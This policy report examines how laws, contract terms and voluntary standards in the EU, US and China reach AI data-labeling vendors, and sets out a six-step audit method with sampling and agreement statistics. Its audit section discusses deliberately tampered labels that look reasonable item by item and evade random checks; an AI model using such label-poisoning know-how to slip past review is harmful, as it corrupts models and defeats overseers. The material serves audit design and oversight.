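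A complete ban could therefore slow Chinese laboratories for a while, especially in specialties where American vendors have the best experts. The laboratories would have the money and motive to speed up the work they had already begun. They could also hire the same experts, who work as contractors in dozens of places, through firms in other countries. Stopping that would require rules on which professional knowledge a person may sell abroad, such as a lawyer's skill in grading contract revisions, and those rules would have little in common with export controls on chips.

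The Chinese government may restrict the trade too. According to Roko's Basilisk, Chinese regulators have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models, and the proposals reportedly include limits on training data leaving China. That would be some evidence that both governments consider such data valuable, but it wouldn't show that either could deny it to the other for long.

### Refusing service and setting conditions

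Controlling vendors seems likely to let a government see what developers order and set conditions on how vendors handle those orders, but little evidence suggests it would let the government stop a determined developer. Vendors are few enough for an agency to visit the main ones, and each holds records on several developers. An agency that could see large orders might notice, months before a model's release, that a laboratory had begun buying training data for cyberattacks.

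A government register of who ordered what would be valuable to a thief because it would combine several developers' plans in one place, which is the danger the Mercor breach exposed. An agency could reduce the risk by leaving detailed records with the vendors and inspecting them there.

Conditions are also limited, because a customer will accept one only while complying costs less than leaving. Suppose an order costs $10 million from a regulated vendor and $10.8 million from a supplier outside the rule, including the cost of switching. The customer would accept a condition that adds $200,000, such as keeping dated copies of every instruction, but would leave over one that adds $1 million. Cheap switching therefore weakens conditions as well as bans, though inexpensive conditions can still work.

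Large customers can set conditions without any new law, because vendors depend heavily on them. Meta showed after the Mercor breach that it could stop work within days. The Pentagon has similar power over Scale, though less over Mercor, whose revenue comes almost entirely from AI developers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all asked for the same security checks, few vendors could refuse.

A rule for vendors alone would not cover the developers' own annotators. If complying were expensive, the richest developers could bring the work in-house, where a regulator of vendors couldn't see it. A rule that applied to a type of work, such as writing tasks that teach a model to find security flaws, would cover both a vendor's contractors and a developer's employees.

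## Laws, contract terms and standards that already reach vendors

China regulates data annotation itself, whether a vendor or a developer's own team does it. In Europe and the United States, most rules bind the company that sells the finished AI system or signs a contract with the government, and they affect a vendor mainly through what that company must require of it. Voluntary standards cover some of what the laws leave out, especially pay.

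### Data quality under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed data-labeling requirements, but they don't apply yet. They cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, the company that puts such a system on the market (the "provider") must use suitable practices to manage its training and test data, including for annotation and labeling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors.

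The provider must also work out what its data are supposed to measure. Suppose a vendor's annotators sort résumés into strong and weak for a hiring program. The provider would have to decide whether "strong" means the applicant would do the job well or only that a recruiter would like the résumé, and check whether the labels put women or older applicants at a disadvantage. It could hardly do either without reading the annotators' guidelines. An annex to the act requires the provider to describe labeling procedures in its technical file where they are relevant.

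Article 10 would have less effect on a chatbot's refusals. Most general chatbots aren't high-risk systems, and people don't agree on the correct label for a borderline refusal, so an inspector couldn't easily call one an error. The required search for bias covers illegal discrimination and effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, but a guideline on explaining how burglars work would rarely raise any of these concerns.

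A separate provision probably covers labeling vendors, although it doesn't mention labeling. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies services, components or processes for it must specify in writing the necessary information and technical access. The act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, mentions suppliers that contribute to training, testing and evaluation. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also takes the provision to cover companies that supply inputs.

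Such an agreement could oblige a vendor to hand over any guidance it writes. That would prevent the situation Anthropic described, where a developer learns from a reporter which websites its annotators may use. But the two companies still decide what information is "necessary". The act's fines, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most breaches, apply mainly to providers and others who sell or use the system, so the vendor risks less.

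The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the 2027 date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

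The law exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organization is involved, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Because the exemption depends on the system's use, the law could cover one of a dual-client vendor's orders but not another. Defense Llama would be exempt if a European ministry bought it for its armed forces, but the existence of a military version wouldn't exempt the public version of Llama. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security. A vendor that labels drone footage for border police, for example, might not know whether the exemption applies.

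### What developers must disclose

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, took effect in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation that covers where their training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. The EU's AI Office can ask for this documentation, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

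Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet these duties. The code includes a documentation form on which they describe the methods and resources they used to annotate data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. European officials can therefore ask some of the largest developers how they obtain their labels, though a developer could complete the form with a short description that doesn't name a vendor or quote a labeling guideline.

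The public learns less. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, and the official template covers both pretraining and post-training. But they only have to give a general description of private datasets that aren't already publicly known.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, also requires a public summary. It applies to developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use and covers fine-tuning and testing data. The summary must identify the sources or owners of the datasets, state whether the developer bought or licensed any of them, and describe the types of labels in any labeled data. A developer might have to disclose that it uses preference labels, but not what its annotators counted as the better answer. Because the law requires only a "high-level summary", a developer may try to describe its vendors simply as contractors.

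AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so California's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces developers to give away trade secrets. The law exempts systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes if only a federal agency can use them, so a public model doesn't become exempt merely because the Pentagon also buys it.

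### China's rules for annotation

China comes closest to regulating labeling vendors directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, require companies that use human labeling while developing a public AI service to write clear and specific labeling rules, train the annotators and check samples of their work. Regulators can require a company to explain its labeling rules and the sources of its training data. The measures don't cover AI that isn't offered to the public in mainland China, so they would exclude most military systems.

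Two national standards, both in effect since November 1, 2025, set out procedures for these duties. SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), from China's market regulator, applies to the organizer of the annotation, meaning whoever is directly responsible for its quality, which could be a vendor or a developer's own department. SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) places similar duties on the company that offers the chatbot.

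A vendor with an order for 10,000 items for a Chinese chatbot would start by securing its platform and workplace. The labeling platform needs regular security checks and logs detailed enough to trace what happened to the data. An office needs controlled entry, while annotators who work elsewhere need secure devices and connections. The annotation standard also recommends separate storage for safety data, which is used to train a model to respond safely to dangerous requests.

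The vendor then writes the labeling rules. These rules must include the goal, the data format, the method and the measures of quality, with separate rules for safety data and for data that teaches ordinary tasks. Annotators also need examples of good and bad work, and instructions for responding to risky requests. In one of the standard's examples, a user asks how to download pirated software. The good answer refuses and suggests legal alternatives, while the bad one offers download addresses. In another, the bad answer recommends Nanjing to a user who plans to visit Beijing.

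Before starting work, annotators must pass a test on the relevant laws, the labeling rules, the software, data security and how to recognize risky content. The vendor must repeat the training and the test periodically, or when the rules change significantly, and suspend anyone who fails.

The work is divided among four roles: annotators label the items, reviewers check them, arbitrators settle disputes, and supervisors inspect samples of everyone's work. Nobody may both label and review within the same task. Arbitrators must keep records of their decisions, so an inspector could discover disagreements between annotators even if the finished labels didn't show them.

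Before delivery, either people who didn't work on the batch check a random sample of it, or software checks the labels and people then check a sample of its results. At least one reviewer must approve every safety item. For each correction, the vendor records both versions of the label, who made each one and when. If inspectors find illegal or harmful content in the ordinary task data, the vendor must discard the batch.

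The vendor must also discard the batch if more than 5 percent of the safety items fail. The standard recommends that safety items make up at least 3 percent of the data, or 300 of the 10,000, so 16 failures would void the order. It also recommends at least 200 items for each main type of risk, or 6,200 for the 31 types on the official list. The second minimum is higher than the first for any dataset smaller than about 207,000 items.

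An earlier draft was stricter. SAMR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024) recommended that safety items make up 30 percent of fine-tuning data, ten times the share in the final version, and didn't let anyone hold two roles in the same task. It also stated a preference for labeling platforms made in China, which the final version dropped. The draft named only three drafting organizations, none of them a commercial AI developer. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's cloud company helped write the final version, which may help explain the changes.

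The Chinese standards also prescribe values in detail. Their list of risks starts with content that violates "socialist core values", including anything that harms the national image, and goes on to discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. Two vendors with no clients or annotators in common would still have to apply this list. If their clients' models gave similar answers about Chinese politics, regulation would be a more likely cause than a shared vendor.

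The basic requirements also limit refusals. A chatbot must refuse obviously extreme questions and clear attempts to obtain illegal or harmful content, but it must answer everything else. The recommended tests include at least 500 questions that a model shouldn't refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. A vendor whose annotators favored refusal when in doubt could therefore cause its client to fail the tests.

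These Chinese standards also affect American vendors that sell to Chinese laboratories. A company may use purchased data to train a public chatbot only if it has a valid contract, the seller's commitments on the data's source, quality and safety, and evidence supporting those commitments. It must also sample each source and reject any in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. If Alibaba used Mercor's data in such a chatbot, it would have to ask Mercor where the data came from. The export proposals in Washington would stop such sales.

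Both standards are formally voluntary. *GB/T 45674-2025 English PDF* (2025), a page from a seller of translated standards, lists the annotation standard as "recommended". But the basic requirements support the government's registration process for chatbots, so developers have a strong reason to follow them. In a note to its English translation, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. The padded deliveries that Huxiu described in 2026 also suggest that many vendors don't check their work as the annotation standard requires.

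### Security rules for Pentagon contractors

The Pentagon's main security check on contractors is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which it began writing into contracts on November 10, 2025. The program covers contractors that handle nonpublic government information on their own unclassified systems, and subcontractors that receive that information. Classified systems have separate rules.

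At the lowest level, a contractor checks itself against 15 basic requirements every year. Level 2 protects more sensitive material, called controlled unclassified information, and has 110 requirements. Under the Pentagon's schedule, outside certification was to become a regular condition of Level 2 contracts from November 10, 2026. A contractor that scores 88 out of 110 and meets the most important requirements can get conditional approval, but it must fix the rest within 180 days. A small number of contractors need Level 3, which adds 24 requirements and a government inspection.

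These rules would stop a vendor from sending controlled images to an anonymous crowd. CrowdFlower sent Google's Maven images to such a crowd, though it isn't publicly known whether they counted as controlled information. Level 2 requires a contractor to identify its users and screen people before giving them access, but it doesn't require correct labels or sensible guidelines. If guidelines contain controlled information, the vendor has to protect the file, but nobody checks the instructions in it.

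CMMC has little effect on a vendor's commercial work. The assessment covers the systems that handle or protect government information, so a vendor can do its Pentagon work on a separate network and have only that network certified. The Google manuals that Scale left open to anyone with a link would have been outside the assessment if Scale kept them on a separate commercial system. The program also exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a dataset that a vendor sells unchanged to many customers.

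Other transaction agreements are another gap, because the standard CMMC contract clause doesn't automatically apply to them. Scale's $500 million agreement is one, so its security terms depend on what officials negotiated.

### "Unbiased AI" in federal purchasing

Federal guidance on "unbiased AI" comes closer to annotation guidelines because it concerns a model's answers. President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

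The White House budget office turned these principles into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04 of December 11, 2025. Agencies must obtain a usage policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. When they need more, they can ask about training and other steps that affect the answers. A seller that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay to have the model removed.

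An agency could use this guidance to ask how annotators rated answers about vaccines or elections, but it doesn't have to, and annotation guidelines aren't among the documents that every seller must provide. The word "intentionally" also creates a gap. If a vendor's annotation guidelines tilted a model's answers without the developer's knowledge, the developer could argue that it didn't intend the tilt.

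The guidance binds agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell them language models. A labeling vendor has to follow it only if a developer passes the terms on. The guidance could still change a vendor's commercial work, because a developer that sells much the same model to all its customers may rewrite its guidelines once for all of them.

The executive order allowed exceptions for national security systems, but the Pentagon has a similar policy. In an AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth told the department's AI office to create benchmarks for a model's objectivity and make them a main criterion for purchases. Hiring a data-labeling vendor to write those benchmarks would carry the same risk of a conflict of interest as Scale's 2024 testing contract.

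### Voluntary standards for data and sourcing

ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards, gives companies a recognized way to measure the quality of data for machine learning. Most of the series appeared in 2024. One part defines measures such as accuracy, completeness and consistency. Another sets requirements for managing quality, and a third gives guidance on the process, including how to organize labeling. The series has no military exemption, but it binds a vendor only if a customer writes it into a contract.

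A dataset can do well on such measures and still be strongly slanted. If every annotator followed Surge's leaked rule on office break-ins, the labels would be highly consistent, but they would be just as consistent if everyone followed the opposite rule.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI developers, published guidance in 2021 and 2022 for companies that order data work. The group asks these companies to pay workers above the local living wage, try out a task before launching it, choose suitable workers, test the instructions and keep a channel open for questions. A trial of Meta's job in Brazil might have shown that 40 posts an hour left workers too little time to judge them. Google DeepMind worked with the group to apply the guidance. Nobody inspects companies that say they follow it.

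### Fairwork's assessment of Appen

Fairwork, a research project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the Berlin social science center WZB, investigates individual vendors. Fairwork (2025) gave Appen 4 points out of 10 for working conditions at its center in Imus, Philippines, where about 1,400 people processed data when the assessment began.

Fairwork scores companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only after the first. Fairwork awards a point only when there is enough evidence, so a missing point doesn't prove the company broke the standard. For Appen, researchers studied public records and company documents, visited the site in November 2024, surveyed 129 workers and interviewed 14. External reviewers then scored the evidence separately before everyone agreed on a provisional score. Appen could submit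 more evidence before the final score in October 2025.

The survey reached about 9 percent of the workforce and wasn't meant to be representative. Appen's managers helped advertise it, which could have affected who responded. However, the researchers asked workers not to give their company email addresses and kept the answers confidential.

Appen earned one point for paying at least the minimum wage, two for management and one for representation. Basic pay was about 644 pesos a day ($11), above the legal minimum of 560, but 57 percent of those surveyed worried about living costs most of the time or always. Appen argued that the living wage estimate Fairwork used was meant for a whole family, which may have several earners. The research foundation that produces the estimate recommended applying it to each worker, because it can't know how many people in a family earn wages. Fairwork followed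 that advice and did not give Appen the living wage point.

Appen received no points for conditions or contracts. On some projects, software counted workers as idle after two minutes without activity, and one woman said she asked colleagues to click her mouse so she could go to the toilet. When a client had no work, Appen could send people home without pay. Managers said this usually lasted no more than a week, but the same woman said she had sometimes waited months.

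Appen made 15 changes during the Fairwork assessment. It gave content moderators ten extra days of paid leave and more counseling, improved the process for appealing dismissals and quality scores, and stopped using a program that could monitor workers' screens. It also removed trade union membership from the data it could collect about workers. Appen earned its point for representation by starting a monthly forum where workers can raise concerns, so at least one of its four points came from a change Fairwork prompted. It had not yet offered permanent contracts to long-serving workers or paid leave to those in their first year, though managers said both were near-term goals.

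The score covers one site with formal employees, while Appen claims a remote workforce of more than a million, so it is little evidence about freelancers like the Brazilians who checked posts for Meta. Fairwork also requires a contract to name the company that hires the worker, but not the final customer, so a vendor could get full marks without telling annotators that their work was for the military.

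Few other vendors have had such a review. Silva found that Fairwork had assessed four of the 30 firms in SOMO's count, and all four scored below 5. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation of it "overly subjective in key areas". Appen told SOMO that it had since introduced rates that pay all its contributors at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage.

Fairwork can't fine anyone, so it also tries to influence vendors through their customers. Its certification scheme asks large companies to write Fairwork's standards into their supplier contracts, with a follow-up audit one or two years later.

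### Developers' own terms

Some developers already have rules for suppliers. Amazon told SOMO that its Supply Chain Standards apply to every supplier and require safe conditions and respectful treatment. Google has guidelines for the ethical sourcing of data work. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic mentions a commitment to fair pay and standards for workers' wellness in its procurement contracts, but outsiders can't read those contracts.

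Only the developer can enforce such terms, usually by withholding work, and it also benefits from low prices. Microsoft's human rights assessment of its AI supply chain identified low wages, unpaid labor and unsafe conditions as risks. Silva concludes that outsiders can hardly judge whether developers' commitments work, because the companies disclose so little about their vendors. An EU directive on corporate due diligence could eventually require some of these checks, though lawmakers have weakened it.

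### What no instrument checks

None of these laws, terms or standards measures how a vendor's choices change a model's values. China's standards come closest, but they check whether annotators applied the government's list of risks, so an inspector following them would have no reason to ask what else the model learned from the vendor's guidance. The American guidance on neutrality applies to the finished model, where a vendor's influence is mixed with the effects of everything else in training.

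These rules do even less to keep one client's work separate from another's. China recommends storing safety data separately from other data, even if both belong to one client. CMMC protects the Pentagon's information, but it doesn't stop a vendor's staff from using what they learned from OpenAI on a project for Google. Confidentiality clauses in private contracts may forbid that, but a client would have trouble checking whether the vendor had complied.

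The table shows what each instrument requires of labeling work as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Worker conditions | Security | Data quality | Influence on values | Separation of clients | Military work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | No | Protection against tampering with training data | Yes | Discrimination and similar harms only | No | Exempt if exclusively military |
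| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | No rule for labeling | Disclosure | No | No | Exemption covers exclusively military systems |
| California's AB 2013 | No | No | Disclosure | No | No | Exempt if only federal agencies can use the system |
| China's measures and standards | Training, but not pay | Yes | Yes | Prescribes values, doesn't measure a vendor's influence | No | Binding measures cover public services only |
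| CMMC | No | Yes, for government information | No | No | No | Covered, with gaps for some agreements |
| US "unbiased AI" guidance | No | No | Accuracy of the model's answers | Checks the finished model | No | Exceptions for national security systems |
| ISO/IEC 5259 (voluntary) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No exemption |
| Partnership on AI guidance (voluntary) | Yes | No | Trial runs and tested instructions | No | No | No exemption |
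| Fairwork (voluntary) | Yes | Workers' own data only | No | No | No | No exemption |
| Developers' supplier terms | Some | Some | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

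## What an audit of a vendor could establish

An independent auditor could find out what instructions a vendor gave its annotators, whether the annotators followed them, and whether people working for one client could open another client's files. Current laws and standards leave most of this unchecked. But the auditor couldn't tell from the vendor's records alone what a model had learned from the labels.

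No standard procedure for such an audit appears to exist, but an auditor could assemble one from practice in accounting, pollution control, AI testing and annotation research. The auditor would specify the claim to check, collect current and earlier guidelines, trace a sample of labels to the instructions and annotators behind them, have other people relabel part of the sample, test whether the vendor keeps its clients separate, and report to a named party. Each of these six steps has a precedent, though nobody is known to have carried out all of them at a vendor.

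### The audit, step by step

Suppose a vendor has delivered a million preference labels to a chatbot's developer, including some on the burglary question. An audit could test whether annotators on this order worked only from the developer's guidelines, with no extra instructions from the vendor. The claim that the labels are neutral is too vague to test.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an auditor write down the question, the methods and the evidence needed before testing begins, and justify any later change. Otherwise an auditor could run twenty tests and report only the three that came out well. The paper also recommends limiting each finding to the version examined, so that a good result on one order doesn't become a general endorsement of the vendor.

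The auditor then collects everything that could have influenced the annotators, including worked examples, lists of permitted websites and managers' answers in chat rooms. The auditor also needs earlier versions of these materials to judge each label by the rules in force when it was made.

A vendor could give an auditor an edited copy of its records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it unnoticed. The scale was written for audits of AI agents, but it also suits vendors. A manager's recollection would get 0, and a log that the vendor can edit but its annotators can't would get 1. To reach 2, the vendor could compute a digital fingerprint of each guideline on the day it took effect and deposit the fingerprint with an outsider. Any later edit to the guideline would produce a different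 fingerprint.

A genuine record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of web pages in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit, so a correct fingerprint might have covered only the first part of a page. Similarly, a vendor's archive might hold every manual but no chat messages. Each record therefore needs a note of what it covers and what it leaves out.

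In the third step, the auditor draws a random sample from the delivered file and asks who made each label, when, under which version of the guidelines, and whether anyone changed it afterward. A label that nobody can trace may have come from an undeclared subcontractor. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a vendor would choose its tidiest records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar random checks to detect selective disclosure by AI developers.

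New annotators, randomly split into two groups, then relabel part of the sample. One group gets all the instructions the vendor used, and the other gets only the developer's. If 90 percent of the first group's labels favor refusing borderline requests, compared with 70 percent of the second group's, the vendor's additions probably caused the difference. In the burglary example, a difference of that size raised the refusal rate from 84 to 99 percent.

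Language models could do this relabeling cheaply, but different models often make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent judgment as two. People whom the vendor didn't recruit should relabel at least the disputed items.

An auditor can test whether a vendor keeps its clients separate by comparing staff lists with file permissions, then asking someone assigned to one client to try opening another's folders. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. A vendor could use the same arrangement for managers who read two rivals' instructions.

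Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the Mercor breach had exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. A security certificate may offer little reassurance. According to Data Phoenix, LiteLLM, the software involved in the attack, had obtained certifications through Delve, a start-up that an anonymous whistleblower accuses of generating fake compliance data. Delve denies this. Even a thorough test of permissions wouldn't show what a manager remembers from an earlier project.

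Finally, the auditor reports the results. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the audited company and an oversight body, and giving the public a short statement of the scope, result and limitations. Each of a vendor's clients could also receive the findings about its own orders. Under the proposal, the audited company may dispute a finding but can't suppress it. If it withholds records, the auditor can report "insufficient evidence" instead of passing it. Brundage and colleagues go further and would have auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

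### How many labels to check

The size of the sample depends on how rare the faults are. If a share p of the labels is faulty and the auditor checks n labels at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty label is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has probability p of detecting a problem, n independent checks will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. A 95 percent chance of at least one detection requires roughly 3/p checks.

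| Faulty labels in a million | Fault rate | Labels to check for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 250 | 0.025% | About 12,000 |

An auditor can detect ordinary carelessness by checking a few hundred labels. Finding one faulty preference label tells the auditor little, because faults are so common. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that put the share of noisy labels above 20 percent in many datasets. The auditor would learn more by estimating the share of faulty labels. If it is 20 percent, a sample of 1,000 labels gives an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points.

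Random checks are much less likely to find rare, deliberate faults. If 250 labels in a million are bad, a random sample of 300 has only a 7 percent chance of including at least one. The formula also assumes that the checker recognizes every fault. Accidental mistakes are usually easy to recognize, but someone tampering with the data can make each item look reasonable. If the checker recognized only one in ten of the 250, the auditor would need to check about 120,000 labels. A low fault rate doesn't guarantee a low risk, because small amounts of tampered data can affect a model.

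Correctly guessing which topic contains the bad labels helps an auditor more than taking a larger sample. If all 250 bad labels concern one topic with 10,000 labels, 2.5 percent of that topic's labels are bad, and about 120 checks would probably find at least one. But the auditor would have to suspect the right topic, so records of who could edit the data after the annotators finished may be a better place to look.

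### What agreement between annotators shows

Vendors often cite agreement between annotators as evidence of quality, but the raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 borderline requests, and each prefers refusal on 90 of them. If both choose refusal on 84 requests and explanation on 4, they agree 88 percent of the time. Two people who each chose refusal at random 90 percent of the time would still agree on about 82 percent.

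Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each annotator had chosen refusal half the time, the same 88 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

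A kappa near 1, meaning almost perfect agreement between labelers, may show only that they all followed the same slanted guideline. Screening applicants for agreement, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, also raises kappa.

Comparing two groups with different instructions is more informative, because it shows how much the guideline changes people's choices. The auditor can report that a vendor's extra paragraph raised refusals by 20 points, but the comparison can't show whether the chatbot should refuse. The developer, or someone with a better claim to decide, still has to make that judgment.

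### Checking and paying individual annotators

An auditor should also examine how the vendor identifies careless annotators. Liu and colleagues analyze this as a principal-agent problem, in which a company pays someone whose effort it can't see. In their model, an annotator judges each item carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The company can have an expert label the same items, or it can quietly give the annotator some items twice and see whether the answers match. In both cases the chance of a match is:

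P(match) = (1 + cη)/2

c measures how strongly a match indicates effort. For expert checks, c is small when the two answers are nearly equal in quality or when the expert and the annotator have different tastes. For repeated items, c is close to 1 if careful people usually give the same answer twice.

Suppose c is 0.3 for expert checks. An annotator who is careful 95 percent of the time then matches the expert on 64 percent of items, and one who is careful 80 percent of the time matches on 62 percent. With repeated items and a c of 0.98, the figures are 97 and 89 percent, so the two annotators are much easier to tell apart.

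On three of the four preference datasets in the study, even an ideal expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to keep errors reasonably low. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford weekly checks on that scale could hire the experts to do the labeling instead, though it would then need a way to check their work.

Repeated items are cheaper, but they detect carelessness only when inattentive people answer at random, which is an assumption of the model. Someone who always picks the longer answer would pass every time, and someone who asks ChatGPT, as Meta's annotators in Brazil often did, might pass too. An annotator who faithfully applies a slanted rule would also pass.

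The study also compares two ways to pay annotators. A pass/fail bonus pays extra for reaching a set score, while linear pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The company loses something under either scheme because it can't observe effort perfectly. With n checks, that loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under linear pay. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the loss to about 44 percent of its earlier size with the bonus and 25 percent with linear pay. The bonus mainly motivates annotators near the threshold, since those far above or below it gain little from trying harder.

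These results come from proofs and from simulations based on preference datasets. They assume that annotators dislike risk and can choose any level of effort. In earlier work that allowed only a few effort levels, bonuses performed best. An auditor who finds a pass/fail bonus has a reason to examine the checks that determine who receives it, but the bonus alone is weak evidence of bad labels.

### Who should commission the audit

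The vendor is probably the worst choice to hire and pay the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies do this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission yearly pollution audits under rules that looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their license for inaccurate reports. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements.

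The experiment covered 473 plants and moved a random half to a new system. Those plants could no longer choose their auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were 80 percent less likely to do so, even though some of the same auditors worked under both systems. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution.

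Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show whether assignment, pay or repeat readings mattered most. Labels are also harder to check than pollution, which a second technician can verify by measuring the same chimney, because a second annotator may honestly disagree with the first. Still, the old arrangement in Gujarat closely resembles a vendor choosing a friendly firm to certify its work. Kalkar and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks that didn't get a top rating for their securities from one agency could go to another.

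The table compares four parties that could commission an audit instead.

| Who commissions it | Access | Independence | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Its own orders and the resulting model | Independent of the vendor, but not of its own guidelines | Wants reliable labels; has little reason to publish faults |
| A group of developers | All members' orders, through a shared auditor | Better if no member can choose or dismiss the auditor | Wants rivals kept apart; may ignore a slant that all members share |
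| A defense agency | Its own orders, including classified ones | Independent of the vendor, but also a customer | Wants to protect its information; has little reason to study public chatbots |
| A regulator | Potentially every client's orders, if a law allows it | No commercial tie, but exposed to political pressure | Can act for the public, but may lack skilled staff |

To test whether a vendor keeps its clients separate, an auditor needs access to at least two clients' projects, which one developer can't grant. A group of developers could, and all its members have a reason to want the test. They could pay into a fund in proportion to what they spend with vendors, and let an outside administrator assign the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar fund for AI audits, but theirs would depend on legislation. A voluntary fund could collapse if a large member left after a bad report.

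Both 2026 proposals also restrict the auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and would keep auditing firms from depending heavily on one client. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditing firms could meet that cap in such a small market. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid auditors to sell advice on fixing the problems they find, so a firm couldn't audit a vendor and then sell it an improved quality system.

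An independent auditor still needs good evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander rate an audit by its weakest part. If a regulator appoints and pays the auditor but the auditor relies on logs the vendor can edit, the audit gets 1 out of 3.

No American law seems likely to fill the gap soon. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, and California will let qualified auditors seek official recognition. But Kalkar and colleagues list eight US measures enacted or proposed as of October 2026, and none is aimed at data suppliers. An auditor could ask a developer about its vendors, but Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had rarely if ever seen training data.

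In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen. Evaluators inside a developer could examine what it ordered from a vendor and what the vendor delivered, but they would still need the vendor's permission to see what its managers told annotators.

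### Objections and partial remedies

Vendors and developers will object that an audit exposes trade secrets, since an auditor who visits several vendors could learn the plans of much of the industry. To limit this risk, the auditor could read clients' instructions only on the vendor's premises or on a monitored computer, under a confidentiality agreement with real penalties. Different auditors could examine different clients' projects, while one person compares only the permissions. A waiting period before an auditor may join a developer would also help, but Brundage and colleagues warn that the pool of experts is small and that a long wait could shrink it further.

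Classified work is harder for outsiders to audit. Auditors with security clearances could examine it and report to the agency's inspectors. Other clients would learn only that an audit took place and what it excluded. An auditor without clearance could check the commercial side for staff who also work on defense projects, if the vendor is allowed to disclose their names. Neither audit alone would show whether experience from a classified project had influenced a commercial one.

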